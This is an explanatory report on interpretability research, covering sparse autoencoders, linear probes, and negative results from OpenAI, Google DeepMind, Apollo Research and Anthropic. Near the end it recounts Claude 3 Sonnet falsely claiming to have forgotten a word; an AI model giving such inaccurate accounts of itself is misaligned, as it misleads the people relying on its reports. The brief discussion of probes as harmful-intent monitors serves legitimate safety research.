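# Interpretability teams that report negative results on their own methods

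## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and negative results

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces more text. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the rules that the arithmetic follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits the work of recovering those rules into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

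Since 2023, several teams in this field have published evidence against methods they had built or promoted themselves. In the central case, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool for the first of those steps, had performed worse than linear probes, a much simpler technique, in a test on detecting harmful intent. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

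### Why single neurons are hard to read

At each word or word fragment, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Interpreting activations one neuron (roughly, one entry) at a time works in some image networks, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. It mostly fails in language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

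The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form. In that account, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Concepts whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If each concept is rare, two of them are seldom active together and the interference does little harm.

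Elhage and colleagues, all but one at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on tiny networks that had to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

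In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two concepts in a single number, using +1 for one and −1 for the other. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately fails only when both concepts occur at once and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, that happens in one text out of ten thousand. A linear decoder can account for at most half of the variation in either concept, however rare the concepts are. So a poor score from a linear method does not prove that a concept is missing from the network.

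How far this holds in large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence of superposition than they look. If there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that this happens when two concepts are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees away from two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts.

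### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to find many more directions than a model has neurons. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can't do this, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few active units at a time from a very large set, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. This report calls these units latents. Anthropic's papers call them features, a word that others reserve for the concepts the model itself uses.

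An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation list x into a much longer list of latents f:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

E is a table of weights, b and c are offsets that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Most latents therefore come out as exactly zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss with two terms:

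loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all latent values times a constant λ that the researcher picks. The columns of D must have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes this standard recipe before proposing a variant. Many later versions control sparsity in other ways.

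Here is a worked example, in which all the numbers are invented. A layer has two neurons, and on some sentence x = (3, 4). The SAE has three latents with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, c is zero, and the offsets b are −3, −4 and 0. The latents are then:

- A: 3 − 3 = 0
- B: 4 − 4 = 0
- C: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

The decoder outputs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

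If the offsets are instead 0, 0 and −5, the latents become A = 3, B = 4 and C = 0. The decoder still outputs exactly (3, 4), and the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training moves towards the first version because its loss is lower. But suppose the sentence comes from a French contract, A means "French", B means "legal language", and the model actually represents the sentence as those two concepts together. Training then favours merging them into a single latent, "French legal text", and leaving the "French" latent inactive on a French sentence. Shi and colleagues describe a similar effect in trained SAEs, called absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific one has taken over.

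The penalty also distorts sizes. Lowering C from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the less accurate value has a lower total loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built their gated SAE mainly to remove this shrinkage.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

To build a linear probe, a researcher first names a concept, then collects activations from examples with and without it and fits a simple classifier (usually logistic regression). The classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. This kind of probe is also called a dense probe because it uses every entry of x. It finds only concepts the researcher thought to name, and it can pick up information that the model never uses. For example, Shi and colleagues describe probes that could predict castling rights in chess from an *untrained* network, because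 castling rights correlate with the move number.

An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its input is only the SAE's latents, and often only k of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose the k latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training examples. Their main experiments used k = 16 and k = 128, out of SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million latents. The reasoning was that if latents match concepts, a few of them should be enough, and a classifier with so few inputs is less likely to fit accidental patterns in a small or messy training set.

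The usual score for such classifiers is AUROC (Kantamneni and colleagues write AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, again with invented numbers, if two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but also means it does not measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

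A classifier can look better than it is when its test data come from the same source as its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ in kind. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested it on sentences in another language. OOD results matter more than ordinary ones for safety work because a deployed monitor will encounter kinds of text that its training set didn't include.

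To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs, or fixes a latent at a chosen value, and observes how the output changes. Unlike probing, which only reads activations, this tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Strong steering can bring out the concept but ruin the rest of the text, so researchers can conclude little from a result at a single strength.

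### Scores without an answer key

A probe comes with labels, and the labels show whether it is right. An SAE has nothing comparable. No list exists of the concepts that a language model uses, so there is no ground truth against which to compare the latents. Researchers fell back on quantities that they could measure:

- **L0**, the average number of latents active at once (lower is sparser);
- **explained variance**, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE rebuilds;
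- **loss recovered**, a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations;
- **interpretability ratings**, in which people or another language model judge whether a latent has a clear meaning.

These metrics were proxies for usefulness, and the people who used them knew it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that an SAE could score well on L0 and loss recovered and still not help with interpretability work, and that there was no consensus on how to assess usefulness for downstream tasks. A downstream task here is one that can be described and scored without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. Researchers kept using the proxies because they took little compute and were easy to improve, and because the alternative was to pick a real task on which SAEs might do worse than other methods.

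Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can explain most of the variance in a set of activations while missing most of the directions that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, so the learned directions could be checked against the true ones. In the more realistic of its two set-ups, some concepts were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance there, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. The artificial directions were random and unrelated to each other, which real concepts surely are not, so these percentages should not be applied to language models.

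The same team then trained SAEs on real models while holding part of the weights at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent. A high score on these measures is therefore not good evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. The results don't show that SAEs learn nothing, however. Shi and colleagues stress that the remaining weights were still trained, and they cite a task with a known internal mechanism on which SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse.

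Board games provide partial ground truth for evaluating SAEs because the position on the board is known. Shi and colleagues report a study of a chess-playing model in which the best SAEs scored 0.48 at matching single latents to facts about the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. SAEs trained on an untrained network scored 0.11. The SAEs had clearly captured some of the model's information about the board, but much less than the probes recovered.

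### Kinds of negative report, and delay

A negative result can reach the public in quite different forms, and the differences affect how much it should change anyone's mind.

The mildest kind of negative result is a limitation reported beside a positive claim. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, claimed that gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. In the same paper, they reported a blind comparison in which raters found gated latents only slightly easier to interpret, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). This limitation does not affect the claim about reconstruction.

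Testing a method against a baseline requires more of a team. The team has to properly run the simpler method that people would otherwise use, and publish the comparison even if the new method loses. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with public code, and found no consistent gain from adding them to a practitioner's existing tools. How much such a comparison proves depends on the effort put into both methods. A weak baseline makes a new method look good, and a careless choice of latents can make an SAE look worse than it is.

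A decision to stop or reduce work on a method is a judgment based partly on results, and partly on what else the team could do with its time and what it thinks the method might become. A team can reasonably drop a method that works a little, and others can accept its data while rejecting its decision. DeepMind's March 2025 announcement contained both a failed test and a decision, and people arguing about it have often treated the two as one.

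The other quantity worth tracking is the delay between a published claim for a method and the same team's published evidence against it. The delay is zero when a limitation is stated beside the claim. Otherwise, it depends on which claim you count from. The field's first prominent claim for SAEs on a language model was Anthropic's, in October 2023, 17 months before DeepMind's report. DeepMind's own papers for the method, such as the one on gated SAEs in 2024, came later, so counting from them gives a shorter delay. Counting from the team's own claim is the fairer measure of how quickly it corrected itself, while counting from the field's first prominent claim shows how long everyone else went without the correction.

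It is also unclear what counts as a team. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both the gated SAE paper and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose two lead authors were at MIT. So two of the people who had improved SAEs at DeepMind had already published evidence against them before the March report. Both measures of elapsed time also use publication dates, so they cannot show when a team first had doubts or how long a bad result went unpublished.

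## 2023 to mid-2024: failures reported on three other methods

Between May 2023 and May 2024, three teams each published an attempt to explain the internals of a language model, along with evidence that the attempt had largely failed. None of the teams used a sparse autoencoder, but each failure gave researchers a reason to try one.

### OpenAI's neuron explanations, May 2023

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can read the passages that activate it most and look for something they share. Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when they published on 9 May 2023. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. For each one, the team ran three steps:

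1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation marked at each word, and wrote a short description. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each word.
3. The team computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

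In an invented example, a neuron's actual activations on the words "The film opened in March" are 0, 8, 1, 0 and 0. GPT-4, given the description "movies", predicts 0, 10, 2, 0 and 0, so the correlation is above 0.99. If the neuron also responds to months and reaches 10 on "March", the prediction stays the same but the correlation falls to 0.44. A short description of one meaning will therefore usually score badly on a polysemantic neuron, even if it gets that meaning right.

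A good score also doesn't show that the neuron affects GPT-2's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, university class notes, describe a stricter test that the OpenAI team devised. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. This took a lot of computation, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

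When OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, it reported that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered that it accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. (A later outside count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%.) The team called most of these neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores fell in later layers and for larger models, which is discouraging for a method that OpenAI hoped to use one day to check its largest models for safety problems.

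The paper's title is therefore true of a small minority of neurons, at least by that 0.8 standard. The paper reported the low scores openly, though mainly as a starting point. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a larger model wrote the explanations. The team also tried explaining directions that combine many neurons, which it tuned to raise the score. Atkinson and Feucht report that the tuned directions at layer 10 averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons there. Because of the tuning, some of that gain may reflect a lenient score, but it still suggested that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain.

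OpenAI released the explanations and scores for every neuron, along with its code and visualisation tools. Four months later, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used that release to test the highest-scoring explanations, sampling 300 neurons that scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a prediction that the neuron would be active on every text matching the description and on no others. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that matched their explanations, and 50% of the texts that activated them matched. Randomly paired explanations scored zero on the measure that combines these two figures, so GPT-4's explanations did carry information. But among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

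Huang and colleagues explained how OpenAI's score could miss errors in an explanation. The score used ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001" (a frequency invented for illustration), the five random passages include one about 0.5% of the time. The other 99.5% of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score.

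Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If one neuron represents the year, then replacing its value with the one it takes for a different year should change the answer to match. Tests of this kind gave no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

The audit tested the explanations against a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed for them. OpenAI's claim concerned a neuron's strongest activity, while the audit counted any activation above zero. That difference probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain the causal result. The OpenAI team already knew that explanations were overly broad, the error that the 64% figure measures. Its contribution statement credits Leo Gao with noticing this first.

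The team reported the low scores without delay. Four months later, outside researchers published evidence that even the high scores were unreliable. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) revisited the low scores in *NeuronScope* and got much better matches by describing a neuron's several meanings separately.

### Google DeepMind's study of factual recall, December 2023

After OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron briefly, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain one small ability completely. *Fact Finding*, their series of five posts, began on 23 December 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Most earlier successes in tracing a model's computations involved a handful of components. The team wanted to trace a computation spread over thousands of neurons in superposition, and chose factual recall because a model benefits from storing as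 many facts as it can.

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, a model anyone can download, which should complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, all of whom the model already placed in the right sport with more than 50% confidence. The model has to combine both parts of a name to identify the sport, since knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help it work out what a Michael Duncan plays.

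The team did find which layers perform each step. In each layer of this model, attention heads move information between words while, in parallel, a block of neurons called an MLP processes each word separately. The first two layers (numbered 0 and 1) combine the first name and surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into activations from which a linear probe can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, move information about the sport to the end of the sentence.

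Google DeepMind's team checked this by removing other parts of the model. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe built from the model's own weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed most of the earlier components, accuracy was still 85% using layers up to 6, and up to 94% using more layers. Guessing would give about 33%. These results broadly agreed with the account of fact recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, April 2023), which came from a different group, mostly at the same company.

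The Google DeepMind team could not explain how the five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons, get from a name to a sport. Its third post covers two hypotheses and the tests of each.

Under the simpler hypothesis, individual neurons recognise names. A neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only when both are there. Each neuron would serve several athletes, and each athlete would have several neurons. This failed three tests:

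- The five layers should then work independently. But when the team cut the connections between them, performance dropped significantly.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that pass on the sport should themselves combine the two names. In the median case, only about 23% of the combining effect came from them, so earlier neurons had already done much of the work.

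The other hypothesis is that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. Scrambling would help because a neuron that simply adds up evidence from first names and surnames can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe there would do no better than chance. But a probe did better than chance, with about 50% accuracy before the lookup started, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This rules out the hypothesis that the early layers only scramble. A mixed version, in which they also store some facts, fits the evidence, but the team admitted that it was extremely hard to falsify.

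They also found one neuron that identified baseball players with an AUROC of 0.893. Disabling it hurt the model's performance on baseball players in particular. On Wikipedia text, the same neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links", so even this neuron was probably polysemantic.

The write-up includes an experiment that one author had been excited about but later realised could not tell the hypotheses apart, and it explains the mistake. Overall, the team judged that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

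In its fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that the failure might have been unavoidable. A task that is pure memorisation has no general rules to discover. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. The intermediate steps of a network that solves such a task therefore need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and the only complete explanation would be the list of names and sports.

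This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it came after the failure, and the athletes task only partly fits it. Names contain hints, as the 50% accuracy before lookup shows, and the team acknowledged this. They also studied 1,500 facts in 50,000 neurons, which leaves many explanations open. Small networks that have to memorise random labels would give better evidence, because random labels offer no hints. The team trained such networks and found them no easier to interpret, but published no data from them. When a reader asked, the team told him they had left these experiments out because the results were uniformly negative.

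The team had no earlier claim to withdraw here, so the delay was again zero. The posts identify the model, the layers and the individual baseball neuron, so others can rerun many of the tests.

The team stopped after six or seven person-months. They took the result as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, though not against interpretability being useful. They advised treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into activations, and studying those activations with probes and sparse autoencoders. They had not yet tried sparse autoencoders, and doubted that these would have solved this problem. Nanda and Rajamanoharan later worked on gated sparse autoencoders in 2024.

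### Apollo Research's Local Interaction Basis, May 2024

Both of those projects ran into superposition. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether interpretability researchers could work without assuming it. A layer might hold no more concepts than it has dimensions, with the concepts not lined up with the neurons. Researchers would then only need to rotate the axes to a new set, called a basis, instead of building a huge dictionary of directions.

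Principal component analysis (PCA) already rotates the axes, putting first the directions along which the activations vary most. But a direction can vary a lot and have no effect on anything later in the network. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) instead chooses directions by their effect on the next layer. Working backwards from the end of the network, it does the following at each layer:

1. It applies PCA, drops directions that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to vary equally.
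2. It measures how strongly each remaining direction affects each direction in the next layer, across many inputs. This gives a large table of slopes, called a Jacobian.
3. It applies a singular value decomposition to the table, which finds the rotation that best separates these effects. It then drops directions with almost no effect and scales the others by how much they matter.

The rotation is meant to reduce the number of connections between layers, as in this invented example. After the first step, a layer has two values, a and b, and the next layer computes 3(a + b) and a − b. Each input affects both outputs, so there are four connections. Rotating the axes to p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2 makes the outputs 3√2 p and √2 q. Only two connections remain, and p has three times the effect of q. In a large network, fewer connections might make it possible to see separate parts doing separate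 jobs.

The team tested LIB against PCA on two toy tasks. In one, five small transformers that differed only in their random starting point added two numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113. Across the five models, PCA kept about 14 middle-layer directions that did not matter to the output, and LIB kept 3. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA through the attention layer in all five models, but through the MLP in only three. LIB's directions were not clearly easier to interpret.

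LIB did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also isolated a single direction separating animals from vehicles, with an AUROC of 0.932, almost as good as the 0.946 of the network's own output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions. When the team set the LIB direction to the right value for each picture, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction roughly to distinguish animals from vehicles. It doesn't improve the classifier, because setting the direction requires already knowing whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle.

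The method hardly helped on language models. The team tested GPT-2 small, with 85 million parameters, and TinyStories-1M, with one million. They could interpret the first four directions in GPT-2 small, but those only tracked how far into the text a word was. They could make little sense of a random sample of the others. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and no description they tried covered its weaker responses. PCA's directions looked much the same.

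In both bases, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the model's loss rose by 0.1. LIB was only slightly ahead, and the results were noisy. Its lead was more consistent on TinyStories-1M, where the team had used more data. They chose not to repeat the GPT-2 test with more data, because even removing 90% of connections instead of 80% would not have made a new kind of analysis possible. They also found no sign of separate modules.

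Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in their abstract that LIB was promising but, in its current form, not applicable to large language models. PCA is a minimal baseline, as they noted, so failing to clearly beat it is stronger evidence against LIB than losing to a better method would be. They were a little generous in concluding that LIB's results on the toy models were more interpretable than PCA's, since their own tests on the addition task found no consistent advantage.

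The project tested a theory that several of the same people set out in another paper that month, and the team published the method and its failure together. The paper doesn't show how long the team had known about the failure, though its contribution statement mentions analysis of earlier versions of LIB on GPT-2 small, without dates or results. Outsiders could check the rest fairly easily, because the team published its code, the training details for the toy models, and pages showing a random selection of LIB and PCA directions from every layer of GPT-2 small.

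The team suspected that, contrary to their starting assumption, language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. They remained interested in the theory and hoped to extend the method to that case, which sparse autoencoders already allowed for. They had not formally compared the two methods, but their subjective impression was that sparse autoencoder latents were easier to interpret than anything they had found with LIB.

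## October 2023 to October 2024: claims and limits reported for sparse autoencoders

Anthropic began publishing results on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, seven months before Bushnaq and colleagues found that rotating a language model's activations hardly helped. Its interpretability team made the strongest claims for sparse autoencoders in this period and published many of the method's limits, usually next to the claims. In October 2024, Anthropic reported mixed results from two tests of whether the latents were useful in practice.

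### A one-layer model, October 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with a 512-neuron MLP. They chose it because it was about the simplest language model that nobody understood.

The team turned to sparse autoencoders partly because another idea had failed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, several of the same people had suggested training networks without superposition, which might make their neurons easy to read. The team tried this in several ways, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose a text is always in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, each with its own correct next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off.

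- If the neuron is on only for A, the network gets A right every time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Language models train on this kind of loss, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce a language model with one meaning per neuron. This negative result on the team's own proposal appeared about a year after the proposal, in a paper about a method that had worked better.

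That method decomposes a trained model's activations without changing the model. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

One of those latents responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. The most similar single neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team fixed latents at high values, the model wrote text that matched the latents' descriptions. Similar checks worked for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. The team said it had cherry-picked these latents because they were easy to analyse.

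To judge the typical latent, co-author Adam Jermyn rated 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median sample from a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The team used Anthropic's model Claude to repeat the comparison on a larger scale, following OpenAI's method of writing an explanation and then predicting activations from it. OpenAI had scored explanations on strongly activating and random passages, but the team sampled from the whole range of activation, which makes the test harder. Claude still predicted activations significantly better for latents than for neurons. It also used the explanations to pick out the words that each latent or neuron made more likely, with 74%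 accuracy for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

As a control, the team also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of this autoencoder's latents responded to a single word, and the team could not make much sense of the others. This suggests that the original latents reflected something the model had learned, although this depends on the team's own reading of the examples.

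The team was much less sure how much of the model the latents explained, calling this the question it was "least able to answer". The autoencoder scored 79% on loss recovered, and a much larger one reached 94.5%. The team advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", because each further gain would probably require more and more latents and because some latents were not cleanly interpretable. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were never active and another 292 almost never were, and the team left both groups out of its interpretability comparisons.

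The team also had no single measure of an autoencoder's quality. It first looked for one based on information, in which the best autoencoder would describe the activations most compactly, but this did not correspond to whether the latents made sense to people. It eventually combined manual inspection with reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and tests on toy models.

Monitoring a model by watching one latent was also difficult because a concept could be split across several. The smallest autoencoder had a single latent for base64, the one with 4,096 latents had three, and larger ones had many more. One of the three was active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the last on base64 that encoded ordinary text. In one of the larger autoencoders, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The Arabic latent was inactive on the Arabic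 prefix that means "the", where a different latent was active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues suspected that larger autoencoders divide the same concepts more finely, so there may be no correct number of latents.

Anthropic's public summary of 5 October 2023, also titled *Towards Monosemanticity*, presented the latents as better units of analysis than neurons and as a path to breaking networks into understandable parts. The evidence supports the comparison with neurons, at least in a one-layer model. The team put visualisations of the latents from 90 autoencoders online, so readers could look beyond the chosen examples. The team also listed monitoring a model among the possible uses of latents, but did not compare them with linear probes, which can work better than latents even where latents work better than neurons.

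### Google DeepMind's Progress Update 1, April 2024

Between papers, the Anthropic team also posted *Circuits Updates*, regular collections of short notes on unfinished work. A failed replication seldom justifies a paper but can fill a page of notes, so the format makes negative results easier to publish. It also makes them harder to evaluate, because the team doesn't fully vouch for the work and often can't say how much a better attempt would change the result.

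In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format, crediting Anthropic, for a post known as *Progress Update 1*. Its notes covered work that had not met the team's standard for a paper, including replications and negative results. The team asked readers to treat the notes as ideas "shared by a colleague at a lab meeting" and expected to be wrong about some of them.

In several of the notes, DeepMind tested Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic's January update had proposed an extra training term, "ghost grads", to reduce the number of latents that are never active. DeepMind found that it did worse than the older method of resetting those latents during training, and that a modified version did about as well as resetting. DeepMind also adopted one training setting from a list of ideas in Anthropic's February update. The team tried to train autoencoders on small artificial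 models, where the right answer would be known, but had problems with both kinds it tried. DeepMind reported these results within about three months of Anthropic's first informal notes of that year.

Conmy and Nanda's note on steering dealt most directly with usefulness. They wrote that interpretability was not yet very useful for practical work on models, and chose steering as a place where sparse autoencoders might help. They used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had also used for its neuron explanations. Their autoencoder had 131,072 latents, with about 60 active at a time. Most of the latents were never active, and they did not consider the autoencoder especially good.

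Earlier researchers had steered GPT-2 XL toward angry text by subtracting its activations on the word "Calm" from those on "Anger" and adding the difference while the model continued a sentence that began "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda passed the "Anger" activations through their autoencoder and found that the most active latent, which accounted for 16% of total latent activity, clearly represented anger. They then added that latent's direction instead of the full difference.

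When both were tested at many steering strengths, the anger latent gave a better trade-off than the original vector between the share of angry outputs and the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. An output counted as angry if it contained a word from a list of angry vocabulary. This measure was rough, and it missed one output that called the reader a fool.

Weddings went less well. The original vector here was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" added. The autoencoder broke it into latents that were nearly all interpretable, but many stood for trivial things such as a single word, the ending "-ly" or a blank space. Conmy and Nanda tried several ways of using them:

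- Keeping only the latents that they could interpret gave a clearly worse steering vector than the original.
- Taking the difference between the autoencoder's full reconstructions of the two sentences was worse at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.
- Removing two directions that stood for blank spaces from the original vector improved it.

Some of the latents that mattered most were active on the sentence about *not* discussing weddings. Conmy and Nanda could interpret the first few of these, but could not explain why subtracting them made such a difference. They suspected either an unexpected effect on the model or a flaw in their measurements.

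The note tested only two concepts, anger and weddings, so it gives little evidence of how often sparse autoencoders help with steering. It shows that interpretable latents are not necessarily the ones that change the model's output in the intended way. Conmy and Nanda were excited by the anger result, calling it one of the first cases of sparse autoencoders improving control of a language model, but they reported the wedding failures in the same note, with no delay. Others could repeat the work because GPT-2 XL and the earlier steering experiments were public and the note included pseudocode.

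### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

In 2023, Anthropic's team worried that training an autoencoder on a large model could cost more than training the model itself. In May 2024, it announced that it had trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and covered one layer in the middle of the model.

The most famous latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the team fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning this latent up made Claude report an error in code that had none, and turning it down made Claude give the result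 that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

For a few concepts, the team also compared latents with directions found more simply, by subtracting activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. It used the same one or few examples that it had used to find each latent. The team couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This comparison favours latents, but the team acknowledged that a direction computed from so few examples is a weak baseline and said it remained to be seen whether the advantage would matter in practice.

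The paper relied more on two other arguments for the method. First, an autoencoder is trained once and yields millions of directions, while a probe needs a new set of examples for each concept. Second, an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, the team asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A latent for internal conflict was active just before that answer. When the team turned the latent up, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

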